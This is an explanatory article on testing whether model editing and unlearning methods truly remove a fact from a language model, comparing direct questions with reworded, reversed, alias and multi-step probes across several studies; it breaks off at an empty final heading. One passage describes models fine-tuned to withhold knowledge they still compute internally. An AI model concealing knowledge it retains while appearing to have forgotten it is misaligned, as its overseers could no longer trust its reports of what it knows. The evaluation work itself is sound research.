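# Direct and Indirect Tests of Whether a Model Edit Has Removed a Fact

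## What it means to remove a fact, and the two ways to check

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns facts while it trains on text. It stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer, but the weights have no separate entry for each fact that a developer could find and delete. Developers may want to change or remove a fact because it is out of date, false or private, and retraining the whole model for each request costs too much. *Model editing* is a cheaper method that changes some of the weights so that the model answers differently about one fact or a batch of facts. *Unlearning* aims to make the model behave as if it had never learned certain material, without supplying a new answer. In both cases, someone then has to check whether the fact is gone.

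Suppose an engineer edits a model to say that Harry Potter went to school at Ilvermorny, the American school of magic in J. K. Rowling's fiction, instead of Hogwarts. The edited model answers "Ilvermorny" when asked where Harry went to school. But it still answers "Gryffindor" when asked which house he was in, and it still places Gryffindor at Hogwarts. Two easy questions therefore recover the answer the engineer wanted to remove. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) made this edit to a real model, and its measurements appear below with the other studies of chained questions.

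The old answer has two possible explanations, and the reply looks the same under both. The edit may have left the old fact in the weights, or it may have removed the fact and the model worked it out again from other facts. Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, and the engineer never asked to change that or Harry's house. To make the model consistent, somebody would have to decide whether Harry moves to another house or Gryffindor moves to another school with all its other pupils. Baser and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which an edit may weaken a link that nobody wanted to change, such as the one between Hogwarts and Slytherin, another of its houses.

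### Facts, passages and two kinds of removal

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts). To test a model for a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, put the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and look at what the model predicts next. The *target fact* is the triple that an edit aims to change or remove. Its object before the edit is the *original object* (here, Hogwarts), and the object that the editor puts in its place is the *new object* (for example, Ilvermorny).

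A memorised fact, unlike a memorised passage, has no fixed wording. To test for a passage, such as the first page of a novel, one supplies the opening words and compares the model's continuation with the original. A model could lose the ability to recite any page of the Harry Potter books and still name Harry's school, because reviews, fan sites and quizzes state it too. The distinction matters because many methods for removing facts work on text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, turn the triple (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak) into the sentence "James Gobbo resides in Toorak" before they remove it, but a method can affect such a sentence without having the same effect on the fact. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, report that unlearning methods typically erase the exact expressions they train on and leave paraphrased or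 related information in place.

Replacing a fact gives the editor a new object to aim at, and deleting one does not. After deletion, as Wang, Wu and colleagues define it, the prompt "James Gobbo resides in" should bring only random or empty answers. An editing method can imitate this if it takes as its new object the end-of-text marker, the signal with which a model stops writing, so that the sentence simply breaks off. Wang, Wu and colleagues object that such an edit still writes a new association into weights of limited capacity, and may disturb what is there already. (Their own method nonetheless starts from exactly that edit, because random starting points often led to poor results.)

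The two aims also need different comparisons. After a replacement, a tester can compare the new object with the original one. After a deletion, the tester should compare the edited model with one trained on the same text minus the material in question, though such a model usually does not exist. Wang, Jing and colleagues define successful unlearning as coming close to that model's behaviour. The score it would get on a test is the *never-learned baseline*. A refusal does not automatically meet this baseline. A model that had never come across Harry's school might well name some school anyway, and answering "I don't know" to this question alone could reveal that someone had removed the fact.

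### How the methods work

The models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream.

*Locate-and-edit* methods change the weights where the model seems to recall facts. To find this place, Meng, Bau and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name, which made the model lose the answer, and then restored its internal state at one token and one layer at a time to see which restorations helped recover the answer. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, mattered most. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix in one of these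 blocks as a lookup table. The key is the vector that the subject's name produces there, and the value is what the block returns for it. ROME searches for a value that makes the model predict the new object, then changes the matrix so that the key returns this value and other keys return nearly what they did before. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends ROME into MEMIT, which spreads the change over a range of layers, six of them in GPT-J, and stored 10,000 facts at once in the paper's tests. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same line, removes the part of the change that would alter the layer's response to facts it should preserve, then applies the rest.

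ROME and MEMIT search for a new value that raises the probability of the new object, then overwrite the value that one key retrieves in one layer or a few. Neither method checks whether the network also stores the subject's association with the original object in other layers or under another name for the subject.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. *Gradient ascent*, a deletion method, reverses the sign of that adjustment on the text that the model should lose, which makes that text less probable. The objective has no built-in stopping point, and Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that running gradient ascent for long can destroy the model.

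*Preference-based unlearning* borrows from the techniques that train assistants to favour some replies over others. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted material as replies to disfavour and keeps the original model as a reference, so the model changes more gradually than under plain gradient ascent. Wang, Jing and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model towards a stock reply such as "I do not know the answer".

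*Fine-tuning* is more ordinary training, on sentences that state the new fact or, for a deletion, on refusals. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it as a comparison for ROME. They confined it to a single layer and, in a second version, also limited how much any weight could change.

### Explicit and implicit probes

An *explicit probe* is a prompt that names the subject and asks for the relation directly: "Where did Harry Potter go to school?" An *implicit probe* is a prompt whose answer depends on the target fact but which does not ask for it directly. The common types look like this:

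| Type | Target fact | Implicit probe | Reply that shows the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | (Prince Charles, son, Prince William) | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | Prince William |
| Reversed question | (Prince Charles, son, Prince William) | Who is the father of Prince William? | Prince Charles |
| One further step | (Prince Charles, son, Prince William) | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? | William's birthday |
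| Chain of questions | (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts) | Who were Harry Potter's schoolmates? Which house is Ron Weasley in? Which school does Gryffindor belong to? | Hogwarts, at the last question |
| Practical task | (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts) | Address an envelope to Harry Potter in term time. | An address at Hogwarts |

The Prince Charles questions come from Wang, Jing and colleagues and the chain from Baser and colleagues; the envelope is an invented example.

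These types cannot be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. A reversed question requires no multi-step reasoning, as *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) points out. After an edit to "The capital of England is London", for example, the model has to complete "London is the capital of". Success on multi-step questions does not imply success on reversed ones. Meng, Bau and colleagues also found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing a statement and its converse takes two edits.

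Researchers also look for different things in the reply. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) groups alias, reversed and one-step questions under the name *portability*, which measures whether the new object carries over. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example that if an edit changes who the President of the USA is, the model's answer about the President's party should change to match. Work on unlearning instead checks whether the old object is absent. A model can pass one test and fail the other. If it addressed Harry's envelope to Durmstrang, a third school, it would fail the portability test but pass the unlearning test, because Hogwarts would be absent from the reply.

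A paraphrase, such as "Which school did Harry Potter attend?", is a borderline case. It is explicit by definition, because it names the subject and asks for the relation. But its wording differs from that of the edit, and Wang, Jing and colleagues place rephrased questions among the hard cases near the boundary of what unlearning should cover. The difficulty of the test depends on the method. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, averaged over about fifty random lead-ins, so the edit is likely to take effect on a paraphrase that keeps the name. *Editing Large Language Models* substitutes an alias because most rephrased sentences keep the description of the subject and vary only the relation. A paraphrase is a harder test for gradient ascent on one fixed question and answer, because the training did not include the new wording. Paraphrase scores are therefore best reported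 separately and should not replace a test with implicit probes.

The word "implicit" can mislead here because it comes from psychology, where an implicit attitude is one that arises automatically, without deliberation. In the Implicit Association Test, people respond to paired words, and faster responses to some pairings suggest associations that they might not report if asked. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a version for language models in which the model picks "Julia" or "Ben" to go with words such as "home" and "salary". Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave a test of this design to forty people. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, every answer followed the stereotype, which looks more like a deliberate sorting rule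 than automatic association. They argue that "indirect" is the better word for such tests because it describes how the tester obtains an answer without implying anything about the process behind it. Implicit probes of an edited fact are likewise indirect questions, and a different result from a direct question does not show that the model has two kinds of memory.

### The standard scores and the probe gap

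*Efficacy* is the standard score for an edit's success on explicit probes, and researchers compute it in two ways. For CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, Meng, Bau and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model then gives the new object a higher probability than the original one. *EAMET* (2025) requires the new object to be the model's single most probable answer. If an edited model gave Ilvermorny (the new object) a probability of 2%, Hogwarts (the original) 1% and Beauxbatons 40%, the edit would pass by the first rule and fail by the second. Some cases also pass by the first rule without any edit. Before editing, GPT-2 XL already gave the false object the higher probability in 22.2% of the CounterFact cases.

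*Generalisation* is the same score on paraphrases. *Locality*, which Meng, Bau and colleagues call specificity, measures whether the edit has preserved the facts it should not change. In an example from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player should leave Kobe Bryant a basketball player. A method can score very well on efficacy by changing facts it should preserve. Fine-tuning GPT-J reached 100% efficacy and 96.6% generalisation on CounterFact, but the model still preferred the right object for only 10.3% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects, compared with 83.0% before any edit and 78.9% after editing with ROME.

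Deletions have no new object to count, so researchers measure how much of the original answer remains. Wang, Jing and colleagues use, among other scores, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and the word overlap between that answer and the model's reply. Lower is better for both, at least down to the level of a model that never learned the fact.

None of these scores, in its usual form, includes an implicit probe. In the Harry Potter case, the locality score even works against removing the old answer. An edit scores better on locality if it preserves "Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts", which is true and isn't about Harry, but the model can combine that fact with Harry's house to recover Hogwarts as his school. To get perfect locality and leave no route back to Hogwarts, an editor would have to change Harry's house and anything else about Harry that points to his school.

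The *probe gap* is the difference between how much of the target fact shows under implicit probes and how much shows under explicit ones. If the original object appears in 60 of 100 replies to indirect questions and 5 of 100 replies to direct ones, the gap is 55 percentage points. Both scores must measure the same thing. Efficacy measures successes of the new object, so it can't be compared with an indirect score for the old object to get the gap.

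What the model could do before the edit also matters. MQuAKE, an earlier set of multi-step questions, packs several steps into one prompt, and Baser and colleagues report that unedited models answer only 30 to 40% of its questions correctly. A low score after the edit may just mean that the model could never answer the question. Baser and colleagues therefore ask the model about each step separately, and divide a chain's result after the edit by its result before.

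### Four sources of an old answer

A model may answer an implicit probe with "Hogwarts" because its weights still store the fact, because it re-derives the fact from other facts, because the prompt supplies the answer, or because it guesses.

If the fact is still stored, the edit has achieved *suppression*, a block on retrieval, and not *erasure*. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) describes a clear case, in which models were fine-tuned to withhold particular knowledge when prompted to. The answer still formed inside the network as usual, and the choice between it and a "forgot" reply came only in the final layer. This measurement shows that retrieval still worked and only the output had changed, but it cannot show the motive implied by the paper's claim that such models "pretend to forget".

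*Re-derivation* needs no trace of the target fact. A model that knows Harry's house and the house's school can work out which school Harry attends. In practice, re-derivation can be hard to tell from storage. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tested models on questions of two to six steps before correcting the single fact the questions depended on, and the scores were already above zero. It concludes that models may recall answers to multi-step questions without reasoning through the steps. An edited model that still gives the old answer to such a question is therefore only weak evidence of re-derivation.

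A prompt can give the answer away obviously, by mentioning the Hogwarts Express, or more subtly. The last question in the chain above, "Which school does Gryffindor belong to?", does not mention Harry, so "Hogwarts" is the correct reply even from a model with no information about Harry Potter. The chain is evidence of what the model knows about Harry if the model produced "Gryffindor" itself at an earlier step, but not if the tester supplied the word, because the tester has then made the link to Harry.

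Guessing is a serious possibility here because Hogwarts is by far the best-known school of magic in print, and language models tend to give common answers even where frequency should make no difference. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list and was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 occurs more often in text. Meng, Bau and colleagues write that even a successfully edited model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence.

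The source of a model's answer matters more or less depending on why somebody wanted the fact removed. A person whose home address leaks from a model is no better off if the model worked it out from other details. But the source is decisive when judging whether an editing method erases a fact, because a model that had never learned the fact could also derive it, copy it from the prompt or guess it.

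## Reworded, reversed and one-step-removed questions

Researchers suspected early on that an edit might teach a model to repeat a word and change little else. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues designed CounterFact to separate robust storage of a new fact from "superficial regurgitation of target words". Asking a direct question can't distinguish the two, because a model can answer it with the target word alone.

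### Letting the model write freely

Meng and colleagues have the edited model write from a prompt that names the subject but doesn't ask for the relation. They then compare the words in its text with those in reference texts about subjects that really have the new property, giving rare words more weight than common ones. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's profession from physicist to doctor, for example, the model's text about him should share vocabulary with text about doctors. GPT-2 XL scored 31.9 before any edit and 41.9 after editing with ROME.

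Other methods did well on direct questions but badly here. One version of Knowledge Editor, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes, succeeded on 99.9% of direct questions and 95.8% of paraphrases, but its free text scored 24.5, lower than the unedited model's. Some of that drop comes from general damage to the model, because its text had also become very repetitive. A low score can therefore result from a shallow edit or from this kind of damage.

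The Curie edit shows how a shallow edit can leave a model fluent but inconsistent. After fine-tuning with limits on the weight changes, GPT-2 XL wrote in reply to one prompt that Curie developed vaccines, and in reply to another that he discovered radium. After ROME, it wrote in one text that he worked with a fellow physician, and in another that he invented the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers compared the two methods on fifty edits and were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact.

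All of these prompts contain the subject's name, and a prompt without it may never produce the key under which ROME stored the new value. People who tested ROME edits by hand in 2022 noticed this problem. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 placed it there when the prompt named the tower, but it mentioned the Colosseum when prompted about the sights of Rome, and could still mention the tower when prompted about Paris. The testers swapped subject and object in many other examples and always got the same result, which is consistent with how ROME works.

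Cohen, Biran and colleagues created RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2024). All of this work concerns edits that replace a fact.

### Indirect questions about a deleted fact

*Erasing Without Remembering* applies indirect questions to unlearning. An earlier version of the paper covered 13 methods, and in it Wang and colleagues called their collection of tests UGBench. The figures below come from the version in the proceedings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. That version covers 15 methods.

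If the fact to delete is that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, Wang and colleagues want rewordings and the alias, reversed and one-step questions from the earlier table to fail along with the original. (Charles has two sons, so a model that answered "Prince Harry" to the original question would be right and would still pass as having forgotten William.)

The questions came from three sets. TOFU contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and the model has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the set. For the Harry Potter set, GPT-4 reworded the 50 questions that the model had to forget. ZsRE, a set of general-knowledge questions often used for model editing, supplied the logical variants: 96 reversed questions, 73 with an alias and 259 one step removed.

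Nine of the fifteen methods are versions of gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone and with each of two ways of protecting other knowledge. The other six include ULD, which trains an assistant model on the unwanted answers and subtracts its predictions, and in-context unlearning (ICL), which changes the prompt rather than the weights.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the material to be kept. This is a good baseline for TOFU, whose facts are about invented writers, so the model could not have learned them earlier. It is a weaker baseline for Harry Potter, because the model's original training data almost certainly included text about him.

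The table gives the probability that Phi-1.3B, a small model, assigned to the correct answers on ZsRE after unlearning. The score is an average per token, so the probability of a whole multi-token answer is lower. For a three-token answer, a score of 83 corresponds to a probability of about 57% for the whole answer, and a score of 17 to about 0.5%.

| Method | Reversed | Alias | One step removed |
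|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on these facts | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Gradient ascent | 70 | 83 | 91 |
| DPO | 64 | 85 | 93 |
| NPO | 69 | 83 | 93 |
| ULD | 55 | 81 | 68 |
| ICL | 78 | 49 | 68 |
| PERMU (the paper's own method) | 55 | 75 | 68 |

No method comes near the never-learned baseline on any kind of question. Even if the baseline is somewhat off, differences of 30 to 70 points are too large to put down to that. (It may well be off. The baseline scores for reversed and alias questions agree to two decimal places on every measure, although the two sets contain different questions, which suggests that one row is a copy of the other.)

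A high score on an indirect question shows a probe gap only if the same method does better on the direct question. In the Harry Potter results, LLaMA2-7B after gradient ascent gave the correct answers a probability of 68.7 on the original questions and 66.1 on the reworded ones. Wang and colleagues treat the second number as evidence of poor generalisation, but the model had hardly forgotten the answers to the original questions either. On Phi-1.3B, the probability was lower on the reworded questions (40.4) than on the originals (49.9). These results show that unlearning was weak on both kinds of question, but they do not support the paper's more specific claim that existing methods erase the exact wording and leave the rest.

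The shortfall on the reworded Harry Potter questions is also larger than the paper's text suggests. The text gives the gap from the never-learned baseline on LLaMA2-7B as "up to" 43.48 points, but the paper's results show that this is the gap for NPO, the best of the existing methods. All the others are further from the baseline.

The TOFU results for DPO, which trains the model towards a stock reply, show a different problem. On reworded questions about the smallest set of facts, the model's replies shared fewer words with the correct answers than the never-trained model's did (27.5 against 37.2), but the probability of the correct answer was still 60.5, against 15.5 for the never-trained model. This looks much more like suppression than erasure, and a tester who read only the replies would have missed that the correct answer was still likely.

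### Why the answers survive, and an attempt to remove them

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures. The first is that the model was still retrieving the correct answer much as before after gradient ascent. At each layer, they checked where the answer's first token ranked among possible next tokens, and found that it still rose quickly in the middle layers.

The second explanation is that methods train against one wording of the answer but not its synonyms. After unlearning on TOFU, models still gave reworded answers to the original questions an average probability between 9.5 and 17.5. Rewording the questions too raised this by at most 1.4 points. The evidence is weaker here because the comparison did not include a model never trained on the answers, and any model that writes good English would give some of the reworded answers a fairly high probability.

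Their remedy, PERMU, aims at both problems. It first finds the tokens in a question to which the model is most sensitive, by adding up the squared derivatives of the loss with respect to each token's vector. It adds random noise to the vectors of the top 40% and runs the model on both the clean and the noisy question. The noisy run shows what the model predicts when it can't recognise what the question is about. (Meng and colleagues used noise in a similar way to find where a model recalls facts.) PERMU then builds a target for each possible next token:

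target = probability in the noisy run − 0.1 × probability in the clean run

Finally, it trains the model towards those targets. In the paper's illustration, the model is asked which sport Lionel Messi plays. The clean model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.83 and "football" 0.12, while the noisy run gives higher probabilities to words such as "the", at 0.57. If the noisy run gives "soccer" a probability near zero, the target for "soccer" is about −0.08, and training lowers its probability. The probability of "football" also falls, although nobody listed it as an answer, while that of "the" stays roughly the same.

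With 40 TOFU questions to forget, this worked well. The probability of the correct answer on reworded questions fell to 17.9, close to the never-trained model's 15.5. But the advantage shrank as the number of questions to forget grew. With 400 questions, the probability was 40.9, against 12.1 for the never-trained model, and ULD did about as well at 41.2. PERMU also did clearly worse than ICL on aliases, and no better than ULD or ICL on questions one step removed. Subtracting the clean prediction handles synonyms of the answer to the question at hand, but doesn't directly target the answers to different questions, such as one about William's birthday.

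### Three kinds of question about the Challenger disaster

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, report scores that let a reader compare direct and indirect questions about the same deleted facts. Their test set, SUITE, covers four topics: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears. They drew 25 facts from each and asked about every fact in three ways:

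- Direct: "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- Reversed: "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- Indirect: "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?"

The indirect question leaves out the shuttle's name, so the model must first identify the disaster. Each question has 15 versions: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. A second language model judges the replies, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

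Peleg and colleagues trained each method first on direct questions alone, then on the full SUITE material, which adds reversed questions to forget and a more careful selection of nearby facts to keep. They did not train any method on the indirect questions. The table converts their percentages for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, into the number of Challenger facts, out of 25, that the model still revealed in answer to at least one question. They report results for indirect questions only in combination with direct ones, so the difference between the first two columns of each group shows how many more facts the indirect questions revealed.

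| Method | Trained on direct: direct | direct or indirect | reversed | Trained on SUITE: direct | direct or indirect | reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 23 | 23 | 25 | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NPO | 4 | 7 | 23 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| PDU | 3 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| RMU | 1 | 20 | 25 | 2 | 17 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

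GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the facts to keep. PDU treats the balance between forgetting and keeping as a constrained optimisation problem. RMU pushes the model's activations at one layer in a random direction when it processes the unwanted material. JensUn trains the model to refuse, and JensUn++, the paper's own method, also trains it to stop and refuse if it has begun to give the answer.

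RMU has by far the largest gap. After RMU training on direct questions, direct questions revealed one fact and indirect questions revealed nineteen more. Peleg and colleagues also found that RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", even in questions unrelated to the disaster, but not to lowercase "challenger". It had apparently tied the forgetting to the name, so a question that identified the disaster by its date bypassed it. ROME has the same weakness for a different reason, so any method is worth checking with questions that leave out the name.

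Indirect questions added three facts each for GradDiff, NPO and PDU. The gap is modest, and with 25 facts, a difference of one or two means little.

JensUn++'s perfect score also calls for caution, because Peleg and colleagues tuned the methods on the Challenger topic. In a harder test, the model had to forget all four topics one after another. Counting a fact as revealed if any question drew it out, the model revealed 95 of the 100 facts before unlearning, 3 after JensUn++, 14 after JensUn, 29 after NPO and 38 after GradDiff. The methods rank in much the same order as on the Challenger topic, but some older methods lose the near-perfect scores they had there.

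Gibberish replies are also a sign of trouble. In the same test, 84% of GradDiff's replies to questions about the deleted topics were gibberish, as were 77% of JensUn's. JensUn++ produced none on this model. A gibberish reply counts as forgetting because it doesn't reveal the fact, but a model never trained on text about Challenger would answer in normal English.

### When a single revealing answer is enough

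An average over questions can hide a leak. If one in fifteen wordings of a question reveals each fact, the average is under 7%, which looks like good forgetting, yet anyone who happens on the right wording can still get the fact. Peleg and colleagues adopted a rule from earlier work that counts a fact as known if even one reply reveals it, and under that rule the same model would score 100%. That seems the right way to count for a home address or a medical record.

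The rule has a cost, however: it also counts lucky guesses, and more questions give more chances for one. Suppose a model really has lost a fact and still has a 5% chance of hitting the answer on each question. If the guesses are independent, the chance that it misses on all *n* questions is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model that has not stored a fact has a 5% chance of answering one question about it correctly, its chance of answering at least one correctly is about 40% with ten questions, 54% with fifteen, and 90% with the 45 versions that SUITE has for each fact (three kinds of question, fifteen versions each). A test of 25 facts would then count 22 or 23 as remembered, even if the model had stored none of them.

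The real figure for SUITE must be much lower, for two reasons. First, a model that guesses "60 seconds" for one version of a question will probably guess it for others, so the fifteen versions are not independent guesses. If all versions of the same kind always got the same guess, a fact would have only three chances of a lucky hit, and the false-alarm rate would be 14%. Second, the chance of a lucky hit varies a great deal between questions. Few models would guess 73 seconds by accident, but a lucky hit is much more likely when a question has only two or three plausible answers.

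Lucky guesses were rare for some models. After training on SUITE with JensUn or JensUn++, models revealed none of the 25 Challenger facts in 1,125 questions. But one of these methods trains the model to refuse, and the other often leaves it producing gibberish, and a model that doesn't attempt an answer can't guess correctly. The rule thus favours refusals and nonsense over a model that never learned the fact, which would try to answer and sometimes be right. The never-learned baseline should determine how low such a model's score should be.

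Lucky guesses can also produce a false probe gap, because each fact has 15 chances to be revealed in the score for direct questions and 30 in the score for direct and indirect questions together. If a model knew nothing but each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, the first score would be 54% and the second 79%, a gap of 25 points. Luck can't explain RMU's nineteen extra facts, because direct questions revealed only one. GradDiff's three extra facts are less certain. Lucky guesses must have been rare on its 375 direct questions, since none revealed an answer, but the indirect questions may have been easier to guess.

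A simple precaution is to publish the number of revealing replies for each fact along with the worst case. The rule treats two revealing replies out of 45 the same as forty, but they call for different conclusions. Someone who doesn't know the answer would struggle to pick out one correct reply among 44 different wrong ones, so a tester who does know it can make such a leak look more useful than it is.

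### Reversed questions

The two studies have conflicting results on reversed questions. In the ZsRE results, most methods lowered the correct answer's probability further on reversed questions than on aliases or questions one step removed. In the Challenger results, reversed questions revealed the most remaining knowledge. After NPO training on direct questions alone, the model still answered reversed questions correctly for 23 of 25 facts.

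Part of the difference comes from the questions. Peleg and colleagues' reversed questions supply the detail and ask for the topic, so all 25 have the same answer, the Challenger disaster. A model can name Challenger as the shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff without knowing the 73-second figure, since no other shuttle was lost during launch. Twenty-three correct replies may therefore show only that the model remembers the disaster, not 23 separate details about it. Wang and colleagues' questions about different people's fathers, such as Prince William's, have different answers, so a model can't answer them all by remembering one name.

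A more basic reason for caution is that language models often store the two directions of a fact separately. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". This happens because training on a sentence that mentions the Space Needle before Seattle teaches the model to predict "Seattle" from "Space Needle", but does little to teach the reverse. Some facts may therefore be available in only one direction, which researchers call the reversal curse.

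If an edit changes the answer in one direction but not in reverse, it may still have worked perfectly on the association it targeted, because it wasn't meant to change the reverse one. A question that uses an alias is different because it keeps the original direction and changes only the name.

One way to tell a separate store from a weak edit is to add the reversed questions to the training and check whether they still reveal the facts. With NPO, the number of facts they revealed fell from 23 to 0, so NPO can evidently suppress the reversed answers when trained on them. With RMU, the number fell only from 25 to 24. The comparison isn't clean, because the SUITE training also changed the facts to keep, but a difference that large is hard to explain without some difference between the methods.

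Whether an edit should change the answer to a reversed question depends on the relation. "Who is the father of Prince William?" has one right answer, so the reply is informative. "Name a pupil at Hogwarts" has hundreds, so the reply "Hermione Granger" doesn't show whether the model still places Harry there. For a deleted phone number, both directions matter to the owner, because answering "Whose number is this?" gives away the same secret as reciting the number. A tester should therefore report reversed questions separately, and count only those that have a single answer and that the model could answer before the edit.

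## Chains of questions that lead back to the removed fact

An alias question or a question one step removed puts all the steps leading back to the target fact into one prompt. A tester can instead split those steps into several easy questions and ask them one at a time, as in the example of Harry's house and its school. This kind of test grew out of earlier work on replacing and deleting facts.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues built MQuAKE in 2023 to check whether a replaced fact carries over into questions of several steps. It has 3,000 cases, with questions of up to four steps, and the expected answers follow from the new object. In an example from *MAKE* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025), an edit makes Beijing the capital of France, so the model should name the Forbidden City, not the Eiffel Tower, as the most famous building in the French capital.

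Tests of deep unlearning check whether the original object can still be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as deleted only if it cannot be deduced from the facts the model retains. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper's test set contains 700 facts about 100 invented people and 48 logical rules for deriving some facts from others. Baser and colleagues apply the same requirement to replaced facts, call it *deep editing*, and built ThinkEval to test for it.

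### How ThinkEval finds the routes back

A tester can only try the routes she knows about, and a model may connect facts in ways that nobody would guess. ThinkEval therefore builds its map from the unedited model's own answers. It starts with one triple, such as (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts), and repeats three steps:

1. The model turns the triple into a question that leaves out the object ("Where did Harry Potter study?") and answers it. If the answer contains the object or a listed alias, the triple stays. If not, a person rewords the question or the triple, and ThinkEval discards the triple after several failures.
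2. The model answers the question again, this time reasoning step by step, and extracts new triples from its longer answer, such as (Harry Potter, house, Gryffindor). People remove wrong or useless triples and add some that the model missed, such as (Draco Malfoy, house, Slytherin).
3. A program joins the triples into a graph, in which each person, place or thing is a point and each relation an arrow. It lists the paths through the graph and turns them into chains of questions, which go back into the first step.

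The number of paths grows much faster than the number of facts. In one run, the first round gave 5 triples and one path from subject to object, and the fifth gave 83 triples and 133 paths. For Harry Potter, Baser and colleagues let the graph grow until it had 100 chains from Harry to Hogwarts. Their full benchmark, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains of one to five questions. Most have four questions (428) or five (619).

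The *deductive closure* of a graph is the set of facts in it and all facts implied by paths through it. If one arrow leads from Harry to Gryffindor and another from Gryffindor to Hogwarts, the closure contains (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts), even if no arrow leads directly from Harry to Hogwarts. An edit is deep if the target fact lies outside the closure of the graph that remains after the edit. Nobody can check every possible path, so Baser and colleagues also define an edit as deep up to *n* steps if no sequence of *n* or fewer steps leads back to the fact.

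Some of these "deductive" paths do not strictly prove the target fact. ThinkEval has no fixed rules of inference, and people judge whether a chain implies the fact. For example, one chain for (Ward Kimball, employer, The Walt Disney Company) asks which character Kimball animated, which film Jiminy Cricket appears in, and which company produced *Pinocchio*. The answers make Disney the obvious guess, but a freelancer could also have animated the character.

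### Indirect Fact Recovery

To score a chain, Baser and colleagues estimate how likely the model is to give the expected answer to each question, before and after the edit. In the Harry Potter case, they generated five replies to each question and took the share that contained the answer. They multiply these probabilities along the chain, which gives *R* before the edit and *R′* after it. The ratio *R′*/*R* is the share of the chain that survives. *Indirect Fact Recovery* (IFR) is a weighted average of this share over all chains:

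IFR = [ Σ (*R′ᵢ* / *Rᵢ*) / √*nᵢ* ] ÷ [ Σ 1/√*nᵢ* ]

Here *nᵢ* is the number of questions in chain *i*. The sums leave out any chain that the model could not complete before the edit, for which *R* is zero. The weight 1/√*n* gives shorter chains more influence, on the grounds that they imply the fact more strongly.

Suppose there are only two chains, a two-question chain that keeps 0.8 of its probability and a three-question chain that keeps 0.5. The numerator is 0.8/√2 + 0.5/√3 = 0.854 and the denominator is 1/√2 + 1/√3 = 1.284, so the IFR is about 0.67, compared with 0.65 for a plain average.

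The IFR compares a model's chance of recovering the old fact after an edit with its chance before, so an IFR of 0.67 does not mean that the old fact comes out in two attempts out of three. In an example from Baser and colleagues, a model gives the right answers to a three-question chain with probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 before the edit, and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 after it. The chance of getting all three right falls from 69% to 48%. The IFR is the ratio of the two, about 0.7, even though the chain now fails more often than it succeeds.

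A model can answer the last question in the Harry Potter chain correctly without knowing anything about Harry. Multiplying the probabilities also prevents that answer from raising the score on its own. If the edited model never names Ron Weasley as Harry's schoolmate, the first probability is zero and so is the score for the whole chain.

### The Harry Potter case

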